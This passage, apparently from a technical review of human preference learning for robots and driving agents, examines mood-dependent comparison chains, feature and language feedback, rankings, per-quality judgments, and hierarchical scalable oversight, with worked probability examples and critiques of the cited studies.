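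A further set of weights, β_m, governs changes of mood. Each mood has a utility, U_m = β_m · φ(clip), that depends on the clip the person has just watched or chosen, and a mood with a higher utility is more likely to come next. The researchers give the example of a calm driver who has to make room for a car that cuts in. The driver might think that a more aggressive person would have left too small a gap for the other car, and become aggressive as a result. The driver could also stay calm, so the model assigns probabilities to changes of mood instead of fixing them.

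The general version also has a table, G, in which the designer records how likely each change of mood is before taking the clip into account. The probability of moving from mood i to mood j is proportional to G_ij · exp(U_j). For example, if the moods are defensive, neutral and offensive, the designer could use G to rule out a direct jump from defensive to offensive. If G allows no changes, the person keeps their initial mood throughout.

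For the experiments, Basu and colleagues simplified the model to two moods and two comparisons, and gave every change of mood the same entry in G. The table then cancels out:

P(mood 1 | clip) = exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)).

This is the logistic choice formula with moods in place of clips. Only the difference β₁ − β₂ affects the result, so the system has to learn 15 numbers, five for each mood's reward and five for the transitions. In this simplified model, the mood depends only on the preceding clip, not on the person's mood before it.

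The names of the moods are arbitrary, since swapping both sets of weights would leave every prediction the same. To get a single answer, the researchers require the first entry of β₁ to be larger than the first entry of β₂.

### The probability of a pair of answers

Let c₀ be the context clip, a₁ the first answer, c₁ the clip chosen in that answer and a₂ the second answer. The system never observes the moods m₁ and m₂ during the two comparisons, so it must add up every combination:

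P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | c₀) · P(a₁ | m₁) · P(m₂ | c₁) · P(a₂ | m₂),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of m₁ and m₂.

Suppose the context clip shows the cut-off, which gives the passenger an 80% probability of being rushed. The passenger chooses to brake, and that clip continues into light traffic, after which the probability of being rushed is 30%. The second comparison is again between braking and closing a gap, with the same 90% and 20% as before. The table gives the probability that the passenger picks A both times.

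| Mood at the first comparison | Mood at the second | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.1134 |
| Calm | Rushed | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.0108 |
| Rushed | Calm | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.1008 |
| Rushed | Rushed | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.0096 |
| | | Total | 0.2346 |

The total equals 0.34 × 0.69, the product of the two percentages worked out earlier. This happens because m₂ does not depend on m₁, so the sum splits into two factors:

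P(a₁, a₂) = [Σ P(m₁ | c₀) · P(a₁ | m₁)] × [Σ P(m₂ | c₁) · P(a₂ | m₂)].

Each factor in the product covers one comparison and the clip before it. The system calculates the product for every candidate set of weights, then uses Bayes' rule to update the joint probability distribution over all 15 numbers.

### What linking adds to a context clip

Under the simplified formula, the second answer would have the same probability if the system ended the chain after the first answer and asked the second comparison in a new query, with c₁ as the context clip. The system would therefore learn as much from two separate comparisons, each with its own context clip, as from the chain. In this version of the model, the context clips make it possible to learn how preferences change, and linking the comparisons only reduces viewing. Two answers require the person to watch five clips in a chain, six in separate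 comparisons with context, and four in separate comparisons without it.

Linked comparisons could reveal more if a passenger's mood lasts from one comparison to the next. Suppose a calm passenger picks A with a probability of 90% and a rushed one with a probability of 20%. If the passenger is rushed with a probability of 80% at the first comparison and stays in the same mood for the second, the probability of picking A twice is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 19.4%. Among passengers who pick A the first time, 57% pick it again, compared with 34% of all passengers at the second comparison. The rate is higher because passengers who pick A first are more likely to be calm, and their mood carries over. Two queries with a reset in between would not show this link between the answers.

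The general model can represent lasting moods through G, but the simplified version cannot, so it predicts that a passenger who was furious before a clip is as likely to be furious after it as one who was calm. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to capture frustration, which often outlasts its cause.

People may also react differently to a clip they chose than to one they were merely shown. Someone who chose to brake might accept the delay more easily than someone whose car braked without their input. This difference would be another reason to link comparisons, but the formula treats the two situations alike.

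### Simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested whether the system could learn the weights. They used random feature values instead of driving clips so that the road and the car's physics would not restrict the questions. The five simulated users always chose the more probable option and always moved to the more probable mood. After 600 randomly selected chains, the learned weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones, for both moods and for the transitions.

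The researchers then generated 10,000 random driving chains and compared active selection with random selection from this pool, again using five sets of true weights and users who made no errors. Active selection, which used volume removal, was clearly faster for only one of the two mood weight vectors. This is some evidence for choosing chains actively, but the simulation was small and its users were unrealistically consistent.

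Five noisier simulated users chose options and changed moods according to the model's probabilities. The system also learned both rewards and the transition weights for these users, though the weights took more queries. The plot covers up to 2,000 chains, or 4,000 answers, which is far more than a passenger would be likely to give.

It makes sense that the transitions are learned slowly, because the system can infer moods only from their effect on choices. In the worked example, raising the probability of a rushed mood from 30% to 80% changes the probability of choosing A by only 35 percentage points. If both moods led to the same choice, the answer would give no information about the person's mood. The transition weights are therefore hardest to learn when the moods have similar preferences, although they also matter least then.

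The researchers also varied how often the users were in each mood. The system learned a mood's reward faster when the users spent more time in that mood. It could still learn the rarer mood's reward, even though its formula gave both moods equal probability at the start.

### Ten real people

The user study had ten participants. The researchers first learned a general model from 50 chains and used it as the starting belief for each participant, so that the system would begin with a reasonable idea of legal driving.

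In a test of the results, each participant watched an opening clip followed by five ways it could continue. Two were the best available under the participant's two learned rewards. Two more came from moderately altered copies of those rewards, and one from a copy with much larger random changes. For each continuation, participants rated how much they agreed with "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale.

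They rated continuations from the learned reward weights significantly higher than continuations from altered versions of those weights. This does not show that having two moods helped, because the study did not test a single fixed reward for comparison.

The two learned rewards were very close. Their scores for average feature values differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the participant. This is a limited measure, since two rewards can score an average drive the same but a particular merge differently. But each participant's two sets of weights also pointed in broadly the same direction. People generally wanted to drive fast and keep away from other cars, and they differed more over staying near the lane centre and away from the road's edges.

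Participants sometimes preferred the continuation from one learned reward and sometimes the other, but their ratings did not depend significantly on mood. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, one researcher's doctoral thesis, calls the evidence inconclusive on whether people's preferences change.

There are several possible explanations. Basu and colleagues point out that legal driving covers only a small part of the range of possible rewards, and that the system would need more queries to find different moods within it. The shared starting belief may have made this harder by steering both moods towards the same legal driving. They also suspect that their simulator was not realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. Or these participants' preferences may not have changed much in the situations shown.

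The most important missing test would compare chains with single comparisons at an equal number of answers. A fair version would give a fixed-reward learner two ordinary comparisons for every chain, then test how well each method predicts people's choices after different events. It should also include separate comparisons with context clips, since the simplified model predicts that these would do as well as chains. Basu and colleagues did not test more than two moods, longer chains or any task other than driving. They say that further theoretical work is needed to establish whether the system could identify the weights at all with other numbers of moods and comparisons.

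### Empty chains and the limits of a fixed pool

Volume removal fails on identical clips in chains as well as in single comparisons. If each of the two comparisons in a chain pairs a clip with itself, each of the four possible pairs of answers has probability 1/4 in any mood. The expected volume removed is then 0.75, the maximum for four outcomes, even though the system learns nothing from the answers.

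Suppose that, in the chain from the worked example, choosing B leaves the passenger rushed with 80% probability. The four pairs of answers then have probabilities of about 23%, 11%, 22% and 44%. If these are the system's average predictions over its belief, the expected volume removed is 0.69. Volume removal would rank the empty chain above this one, even if the answers to this chain would reveal something about the passenger.

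Basu and colleagues' system could choose only from 10,000 randomly generated chains, which are unlikely to include a comparison between identical trajectories. Nearly identical trajectories are a bigger risk. If, say, 1 in 100 random pairs were too similar to tell apart, about one chain in the pool would have two empty comparisons and about 200 would have one. A chain with one empty comparison can also reach the top score if the system predicts that answers to the other will split evenly. A larger pool would contain more of these chains, and a system that constructs its own trajectories could produce a chain in which both comparisons are empty.

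The fixed pool limits the failure only by making the search less thorough. It also leaves fewer good questions to ask, because the system cannot design a situation to bring out a particular mood. According to the thesis, volume removal works in practice because optimisers get stuck before they reach its true maximum. The thesis suggests using information gain for chains instead, but its chain experiments still use volume removal.

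Evidence from single comparisons supports the change. In simulations from *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), users gave more wrong answers to queries chosen by volume removal than to those chosen by information gain, especially early on.

*CRED* (2026) combines active preference learning with environment design, so the setting of a question can also be designed instead of being fixed in advance. In a study, 25 people each answered six comparisons per task and found CRED's questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. The same approach could help produce context clips that provoke a change of mood, but the study did not test this because its instructions set one fixed reward for each task.

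### Learning several rewards from rankings

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach to mixed preferences. The person ranks six trajectories. The method assumes that each ranking comes from one of several hidden rewards, and it learns those rewards and how often each one applies without needing a theory of what causes a switch between them.

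A ranking helps because the person makes several related choices under the same reward. Suppose that, for the passenger with two opposite moods, clips at high, medium and low speed have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 in one mood and −2, 0 and 2 in the other. Every comparison of two clips still splits 50–50 on average, as it would for someone with no preferences. But someone with no preferences would rank the medium-speed clip first a third of the time, while the passenger would do so only 12% of the time, so rankings can distinguish the two people.

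Myers and colleagues build on a theorem that rankings of K items are enough to identify M rewards if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Given unlimited rankings, ranking six items at a time is enough to learn two rewards, and ranking eight is enough to learn up to six. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so smaller rankings may also work. In another simulation, the system learned five hidden rewards from rankings of six items with better results than the alternatives, even though the theorem guarantees only two rewards for rankings of that size.

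Simulations by Myers and colleagues fill part of the gap left by the driving study. They simulated 100 pairs of people with different rewards and compared one-reward and two-reward models. Over 15 randomly chosen rankings, the two-reward model's error fell, while the one-reward model failed to learn. A single reward can therefore be a very poor model of people whose preferences differ.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing ranking queries. In a simulated moon landing with two hidden rewards, volume removal did worse than random selection. Information gain needed about 35% less data than random selection and about 60% less than volume removal to reach the same predictive accuracy. These tests used rankings instead of chains, but they suggest that the 2019 simulations may have understated how much active querying could help.

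Two user studies compared selecting queries by information gain with selecting them at random. In one, 24 people ranked moon landings after being told either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the system did not know which instruction each person had received. Selecting by information gain reached the final accuracy of random selection with about 35% fewer rankings. In the other study, 26 people worked in pairs to teach a robot where to put a banana, and the reduction was about 10%.

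The preferences in these studies differed because they came from different instructions or different people, so the studies do not show that one person's preferences change after an event such as a cut-off. The system also learns only how often each reward applies, so it could not predict when a passenger will become impatient. It must be given the number of rewards in advance, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and seeing which fits.

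Rankings and chains also suit different assumptions about the person's mood. A ranking of six clips can provide up to 9.5 bits of information, compared with two bits for a chain of two comparisons, but the person has to judge all six clips in the same mood, whereas in a chain the mood can change between comparisons. Showing a context clip before a ranking might combine these advantages, though the ranking would take longer to answer than a comparison.

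### Alternatives to hidden moods

A system may not need moods if its reward can depend on earlier events. *Preference Transformer* (2023) presents a neural network whose reward for each moment depends on what happened earlier in the segment. The network also learns how much each moment matters to the overall judgement. It learned from real people's ordinary comparisons of segments, and agents trained on its rewards solved navigation, movement and robotic manipulation tasks.

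The case for chains is weaker if a clip includes both the cut-off and the response to it, because a single comparison could then teach the system that closing the gap is acceptable after a cut-off but not otherwise. Moods would still matter if the trigger came before the clip, or if people responded differently to the same events. Someone who calmly compares two complete clips may also judge the response differently from someone who has just watched the cut-off and must decide what happens next. An experiment could test this by showing people the same events in both formats.

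Some preferences depend on circumstances that the robot can observe directly. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) studies cases such as a robot that should keep away from a stove when the stove is on. In the study, 12 people described how their preferences depended on context. When the stove was off, one participant did not mind where the robot went, while another still wanted it to avoid the space directly above the stove. For distance from the stove, seven people gave the same general preference and five described individual variations. For distance from a person, six gave the same general preference, two shared a variant and four had their own.

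These differences suggest that a designer should not assume everyone reacts to an event the same way. But the participants were describing rules they could state in advance, so the system could ask about the rules directly. Chains are better suited to reactions people do not anticipate, such as losing patience sooner than they expected.

Research on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, may offer a way to handle lasting moods. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) describes an earlier method by Nelson and colleagues that uses observed context to learn how likely one hidden state is to change into another. Basu and colleagues instead had the designer set the corresponding table, G. A driving system could try to learn G from people's answers, but the transition weights were already slow to learn without also having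 to learn G.

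## What is gained by asking people why they prefer something?

After the passenger makes a choice, a feature question asks which feature was the main reason for it, whereas a chain of comparisons asks for another choice. Basu and colleagues tested the combination of a choice and a feature question in 2018, a year before their work on chains.

Asking for a reason is useful because two clips usually differ in several ways. Suppose clip A leaves more room for the other car than clip B does and also keeps the passenger's car nearer the lane centre. A passenger who cares mostly about room and one who cares mostly about lane position will both tend to pick A, so their reasons are needed to distinguish them. If people pick a clip and name one of seven features as their reason, there are 14 possible answers, which can carry up to 3.8 bits, compared with one bit for the choice alone.

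### How the system interprets a reason

The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward. Write ω_f for the weight of feature f in the passenger's reward, and d_f for the difference between the two clips in that feature. Then

P(passenger names f) = exp(β · ω_f · |d_f|) / Σ exp(β · ω_i · |d_i|),

where the sum runs over all the features and β is the rationality coefficient for feature answers. Basu and colleagues mostly set β to 2.5. If room contributes 0.8 to the difference and lane position 0.2, and there are no other features, the probability of naming room is

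exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0.5)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%.

Suppose the system thinks the passenger is equally likely to have these contributions or the reverse. Clip A is better by 1 in either case, so the passenger's choice of clip provides no information about which case is true. If the passenger names room as the reason, the probability that they care mostly about room rises from 50% to 82%. The feature question therefore provides 0.31 bits of information.

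The 82% depends on how long the list is. If the list also contains five features on which the clips are identical, each adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. The probability of naming room then falls to 53%, and the five irrelevant features have a combined probability of 36%. People would probably not give lane position as their reason for choosing between two cars in the same position, so the formula is likely to overstate how often people name irrelevant features.

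The printed formula also mishandles negative weights, because it takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight. A passenger who dislikes speed has a negative weight for it. If speed contributes −0.8 and lane position 0.2, the formula predicts that the passenger will name speed only 8% of the time, even though speed decided the choice. Basu and colleagues do not say that weights must be nonnegative. But when they estimate β from people's answers, they use a formula with the absolute value of the whole product, which gives 82% again, so the first version may be a notation error. Most of their features are things that nearly everyone wants more of, such as alignment with the road, but some passengers want a slower car.

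### When the reason repeats the choice

The system calculates the probability of a two-part answer by multiplying the probability of the choice by the probability of the reason. This treats the choice and the reason as independent once the reward is known, which Basu and colleagues call a design choice. One advantage is that if someone picks the wrong clip by mistake but names the right feature, the system can still learn from the feature.

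The assumption makes the system overcount evidence when each clip is better on a different feature. Suppose clip A leaves more room but clip B stays nearer the lane centre. Someone who picks A can hardly give lane position as the reason, so naming room adds no information beyond the choice, but the system still counts it as new evidence. With the same two candidate passengers and a rationality coefficient of 1 for the choice, picking A raises the probability of the passenger who cares mostly about room from 50% to 65%. Naming room then raises it to 89%, when it should have stayed at 65%.

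Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model that would avoid this, in which people name only features that favour the clip they chose. Asking for a reason is then useful mainly when several features favour the same clip, because a comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

Passengers may also answer "I don't know", in which case the system updates only on their choice. Basu and colleagues model passengers as giving this answer when no feature stands out, meaning that every feature's predicted probability is within 6.6 percentage points of an even split, or between about 8% and 21% with seven features.

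In a simulation with one true reward, allowing the answer "I don't know" helped. After 40 queries, the probability that the system gave to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers also let the system anticipate this answer while choosing its questions, the probability dropped to 0.23, about as bad as never asking for reasons. They had expected a better model of the user to help, and they suspect that it interacts badly with volume removal, the method they used to choose the questions.

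### Simulated passengers and ten real ones

For their main simulations, Basu and colleagues generated a pool of 7,000 queries from 19 plausible rewards and 40 road scenes. Every clip showed the best driving under some reward, so choosing between clips meant choosing between rewards. They then simulated passengers with 20 different sets of true weights and let the system ask up to 40 queries, using either comparisons alone or comparisons with feature questions.

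When the simulated passengers made no mistakes, feature questions gave better results on all four measures. The system gave more probability to the true weights and to others close to them, and the car lost less of the reward it could have earned. The system's best guess also pointed closer to the right direction, though the evidence for this was the weakest of the four.

Feature questions also did better on all four measures when passengers made mistakes. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers gave the two methods different error rates for comparisons, based on a pilot study with a few real people. In the pilot, the estimated rationality coefficient for comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared clips and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. If the better clip leads by 0.5, people pick it 69% of the time with a coefficient of 1.6 and 94% of the time with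 5.65. The simulations used rounded values of 2 and 5, though the paper's labels conflict about which value was used for which method. If the value was 5 for feature questions, as the pilot suggests, some of their lead came from more reliable comparisons rather than from the reasons.

The pilot result surprised the researchers. One explanation is that having to give a reason makes people look more carefully, and most of the pilot users thought the feature questions had improved their comparisons. But the researchers point out that the two methods chose different pairs. To make the feature answer useful, the system picked clips that differed in only a few features, and such clips may be easier to compare. Showing people the same pairs with and without the feature question would test whether the question itself helps.

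Ten students then each answered 20 comparisons and 20 two-part queries in a lab study, and the system learned one reward from each set. In ten new road scenes, participants chose the driving learned from two-part queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on all four statements, including whether they would like to ride in the car. They rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 on average and were willing to answer them even if it meant extra work.

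However, the study compared the methods at an equal number of queries, and 20 two-part queries require 40 answers. The paper doesn't report how long people took to answer. The results therefore show that asking for a reason adds information to a comparison, but not that it adds more than a second comparison would.

### When people give the wrong reason

The main objection to asking why is that people may not know. Someone can recognise the better of two merges without being able to say what made it better, and may then give whichever reason sounds sensible.

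Basu and colleagues tested a mild form of this by making simulated passengers name features more and more randomly while the system kept assuming a coefficient of 2.5. Performance fell towards that of comparisons alone, but not below it. Random reasons tend to cancel out, so they waste the passenger's time without misleading the system much.

Consistently wrong reasons are more dangerous. The passenger for whom room contributes 0.8 and lane position 0.2 might always name lane position because they think that is what good drivers watch. Each such answer multiplies the odds of the correct reward by 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, so three of them lower its probability from 50% to 1%. Comparisons in which both features favour the same clip cannot correct the mistake, because both candidate passengers would answer them identically. Basu and colleagues did not simulate this case.

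Incomplete reasons can mislead too, depending on how the system interprets the features a person leaves out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats those features as irrelevant to the choice. If someone says they prefer one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the system treats weight as irrelevant, swaps the two mushrooms' weights, and adds the altered pair to its data with the same preference. When a person leaves out five features, one answer yields 31 extra comparisons this way.

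Peng and colleagues report that their method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons in mushroom-picking and flight-booking tasks. In their user study, the richer questions did not significantly increase people's effort. But a feature the person doesn't mention may still matter, just less than the one they named. Suppose the named feature contributes 0.8 and three unmentioned ones contribute 0.3 each, all in favour of the same mushroom. If the system swaps all three between the mushrooms, the person would prefer the other mushroom, by 0.9 to 0.8, and the invented comparison is false.

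*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) makes more allowance for what a reason omits. In the paper's example, a robot must pick up a box large enough for toys. If every large box in the training data is red and every small one is blue, the reward model may learn to reward choosing red boxes. A person can remove the ambiguity between size and color by adding "because it picks up the large box".

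The method turns the person's stated reason into a direction in the space where the model represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's reward into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder, and trains the model so that the first part explains the person's choice. The stricter version requires the remainder to be equal for the two trajectories. The looser version, which suits choices with several causes, lets the remainders differ as long as the stated reason explains more of the preference. Neither version protects against a false reason, since both train the model to explain the choice by whatever the person said.

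Hwang and colleagues tested the model on simulated scenes with swapped colours and on new tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions changed, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method for robots, in which reason labels help the reward model account for safety and smoothness. These methods learn from answers collected in advance, so they show that reasons can help but not when a system should ask for them.

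People may also have correct reasons that the system cannot use. A passenger who disliked a clip because the braking was jerky has to pick another reason or answer "I don't know" if the list has no entry for jerkiness. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs features that people can understand, which a reward model based on a neural network may not have. Peng and colleagues add that some preferences do not break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about bounce, colour or size.

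### Letting people say what should change

With open-ended language, people don't have to choose from a fixed list. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one trajectory and ask how the robot could improve it. The person might type "move farther from the stove". This answer provides the information that both parts of Basu and colleagues' query collect, because it implies that another trajectory would be better and specifies in what respect.

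The system first has to learn what such sentences mean, in a training phase that involves no preferences. It trains on pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how they differ, such as "move faster" when the second trajectory is faster. It learns to represent trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space, so that adding the sentence's vector to the first trajectory's vector moves it towards the second's.

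When a person later comments on a trajectory, the system adds the sentence to it and gets the position of an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then learns from two kinds of comparison:

- The improved trajectory is better than the one the person saw.
- It is also better than the trajectories that other sentences would have produced, because the person could have asked for any of those changes and chose this one.

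The second kind uses the same assumption as the feature question, that people mention what matters most. In simulation, training on both kinds worked better than training on either alone.

A study with ten people compared this method with ordinary comparisons on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave feedback 20 times with each method. In a survey afterwards, scores for the language method were 23.9% higher on average. Participants also rated the behaviour it learned higher over the course of the session, a statistically significant difference. The language method took 11.3% less time per query, even though participants had to type, probably because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient, and one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, while six found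 the language method convenient.

Hirota and colleagues also let the system choose which trajectory to show. It selects trajectories by information gain, computed over sentences instead of choices, so it favours a trajectory that people with different rewards would comment on differently. In simulation, this reduced the number of queries needed. In a further study with ten people, survey scores were 8.31% higher with active querying than with random querying, but the difference in ratings of the learned behaviour was not statistically significant. This study was a weak test of active querying because the random and active selections must have overlapped heavily, with each showing 20 trajectories from a pool of only 32.

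People can explain their preferences in their own words, but the system may still misinterpret them, for example by treating a complaint about jerky braking as one about speed. On sentences and trajectories it had not seen, the trained model got the direction of the change right about 83% to 85% of the time in the two simulated environments. Its errors add to any the person makes. The researchers also built the training sentences from a short list of features, such as speed and distance to the pan, and each sentence covered only one. They say the model is limited to objects included in its training and cannot yet handle vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove."

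### Judging each quality separately

Asking people why they prefer something assumes that they have an overall preference, which may be hard to form. In one task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts toast on a plate. One attempt uses the gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is easy to say which attempt is more hygienic, even though it is hard to say which is better overall.

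Their method therefore has people watch two complete attempts and compare them along several axes, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating, instead of choosing the better one overall. The researchers set the axes in advance, or the people name their own. For each axis, people pick the better attempt or say that the two are equal. A single reward model receives the name of the axis as text and scores the attempt on it. The model starts from a pretrained vision-language model, so it can use word meanings learned in pretraining to connect labels such as "speed" and "fast".

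Asking people to compare attempts on each quality separately largely avoids the problem of wrong reasons, because they only have to judge which attempt was faster or cleaner, not which consideration swayed them. But the answers no longer show how much each quality matters. A person who says that A is faster and B is cleaner has not said whether they would trade cleanliness for speed. Torne and colleagues leave this trade-off open by training the robot to aim for a requested score on each quality. Someone still has to choose the scores, which the researchers name as a limitation.

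They tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per method on each task. Two of the alternatives learn from one overall judgment per pair. One uses as many pairs as the main method, and the other uses roughly as many labels. The last alternative imitates demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

| Task | Separate axes | Overall verdict, same pairs | Overall verdict, similar number of labels | Imitation of successes |
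|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The toast task includes a comparison at a similar number of labels, which the 2018 driving study lacked. Collecting about five times as many overall verdicts raised success only from 0% to 10%, so the advantage of separate axes does not come just from having more answers. On the shorts task, an equal number of overall verdicts was impractical to collect, but the researchers still spent more time on overall verdicts than on the separate axes.

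The cube task favors the method. A robot cannot learn from an overall verdict which of three bowls someone will ask for later, so the alternatives could hardly have done much better than chance. Without that task, separate axes average 73% and the best alternative averages 40%, which is still a large gap.

The axes also let the robot combine behaviours. In a simulated task, it had seen fast and slow demonstrations of putting a nut on the left peg, but only slow ones for the right peg. When trained on separate axes, it learned to place the nut on the right peg at speed, taking about a third less time to place it than when trained on a similar number of overall verdicts.

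Each label took people less time because they watched a pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it. Torne and colleagues put the speed-up at about 1.85 times per label. A pair with five labels, as in the toast task, therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall verdict.

The evidence that people should name their own axes is weaker than the method's title suggests. In three of the four real tasks, the researchers fixed the axes beforehand. Only the toast task let people write their own, and they used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. This task also showed the largest gain over overall verdicts, but no version of it used fixed axes, so the effect of letting people name their own is unknown. The design adds depth to each question, but the researchers did not report choosing pairs by how informative they were.

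### Telling people which feature to look at

A robot can also name the feature itself and ask the person to judge by it. This makes sense if the robot can identify the gaps in its knowledge better than the person can. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a robot extra demonstrations to correct what it had learned. Those who only watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified the feature it was uncertain about. When the robot named the feature, people concentrated on it and the learned reward improved significantly more. An open request for advice would be prone to the same mistake, even though the mistake was about the robot's knowledge rather than people's own wishes.

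Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply the same idea to comparisons. Their robot starts with a few demonstrations of a task such as carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. Teachers rarely attend to everything at once, so the demonstrations may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pass at all sorts of distances from the person. The robot sorts the features into three groups, using the variation across the demonstrations and a language model's opinion of which features matter for the task. It then builds its starting belief as follows:

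- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For underspecified features, such as the distance to the person, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight near zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically favours pairs of trajectories that differ in them. Without this correction, the robot would start with a false belief about the person and use its first questions to undo it.

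The robot can also add an explanation, asking people to focus on the distance to the person when they compare the two trajectories. The choice model then includes only this distance, on the assumption that people did as they were asked.

The researchers simulated two scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, the corrected starting belief improved the robot's performance by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active querying. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in one combination. In a kitchen demonstration with a real robot arm, they left the robot unsure about the distance to a cat. After ten queries, the robot still carried a knife noticeably closer to the cat with the standard method than with the new one.

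Twelve people then answered ten queries per task with and without the corrected belief, and with and without explanations. The corrected belief and the explanations each helped by a similar amount on their own, and using both helped most. People also found the queries easier with explanations, and their workload score was about 17 out of 100 with them and 25 without.

Explanations had done less well in the simulations. When one feature was underspecified, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The difference may be due to attention. Simulated people already weigh every feature perfectly, so directing their attention only removes information, whereas real people can't weigh them all perfectly and benefit from the help. Some participants noticed the drawback. One was unsure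 how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features themselves. Overall, participants showed no significant preference for explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again as the robot resolves each feature, but they have not tested when to do so.

The conditions of the user study also favoured the method. The researchers assigned participants four objectives, such as keeping the cup upright, instead of asking for their own preferences. They then measured how well the robot recovered a reward based on these objectives. They also gave the robot the correct grouping of features instead of having it infer the grouping.

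In the simulations, where the robot sorted the features itself, it sometimes classed a well-taught feature as underspecified. It then discarded good information and performed worse until the answers replaced it. The opposite error, in which the language model dismisses a feature that matters to someone, could last longer. The robot then assumes a weight near zero for that feature, and explained queries cannot correct it because the choice model ignores the feature in every answer. The person may see the problem in both trajectories but have no way to report it.

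## When a task splits into goals and steps, which level must people judge?

The methods described so far require people to take in everything they judge, whether a two-second merge or a complete attempt at plating toast. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study outputs too long for people to take in whole. They prove that judging the steps is enough if people give numerical ratings, but that people may also have to judge the goals if they give comparisons. Their theorems concern how fast errors shrink, and they ran no experiments with real or simulated raters.

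*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as a way to achieve scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check in full. It also warned that lower-level agents might not serve the goals of the agent above them.

### An essay that nobody reads whole

Yan and Lipton's running example is an argumentative essay. A high-level policy, or rule for choosing actions, selects the arguments, and low-level policies write them out. An essay with H_h arguments of H_l words each has H_h × H_l words. People can reliably judge a sequence of at most max(H_h, H_l) items, so they can judge either the list of arguments or the text of one argument. With 10 arguments of 100 words each, the essay has 1,000 words and the limit is 100 items.

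With two levels, people who can judge 100 items at a time could in principle supervise a 10,000-word essay made of 100 arguments of 100 words each. Anything longer would need a third level, which Yan and Lipton do not analyse.

In the formal version, the state s is the essay so far, and choosing the next argument is a high-level action a. A goal function g(s, a) gives the state the essay should be in once it contains that argument. The low-level policy has H_l steps to get there. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 for qualities such as eloquent wording and clear structure, and the essay's value is the sum of these rewards. Yan and Lipton measure a system's loss against the best combination of policies that always reach their goals.

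### Ratings of steps also score the goals

If people rate every step with a number, the system can add up the ratings for an argument and use the total to score the decision to make that argument. If the ratings add up to 70 for argument A and 55 for argument B, A scores as the better choice, even though nobody compared the two or looked at the outline.

This goes wrong if a low-level policy earns high ratings while straying from its argument. A graceful digression might earn 90 points but leave the essay where the next argument no longer follows. Yan and Lipton therefore add a reward κ for ending in the goal state. They set κ to at least 2 × H_h × H_l, which is 2,000 in the example, whereas the ratings for one argument cannot exceed 100. A digression that earns 90 points and reaches the goal half the time is then worth 1,090, while a plain paragraph that earns 60 and always reaches the goal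 is worth 2,060.

Their algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, repeats the following steps for each essay:

1. For each argument it has tried at a given point in an essay, the system makes an optimistic estimate of the best possible rating. This is the average total so far plus a bonus for uncertainty.
2. It works backwards from the last argument to the first, adding to each estimate the best value obtainable from the rest of the essay.
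3. It writes the essay, choosing the argument with the highest total at each point.
4. People rate every step. The ratings train the low-level policies, and their sums update the averages.

The bonus makes the system explore. An argument that averages 60 and has a bonus of 25 because the system has tried it only four times beats one that averages 70 and has a bonus of 5. An argument the system has never tried gets the highest possible value.

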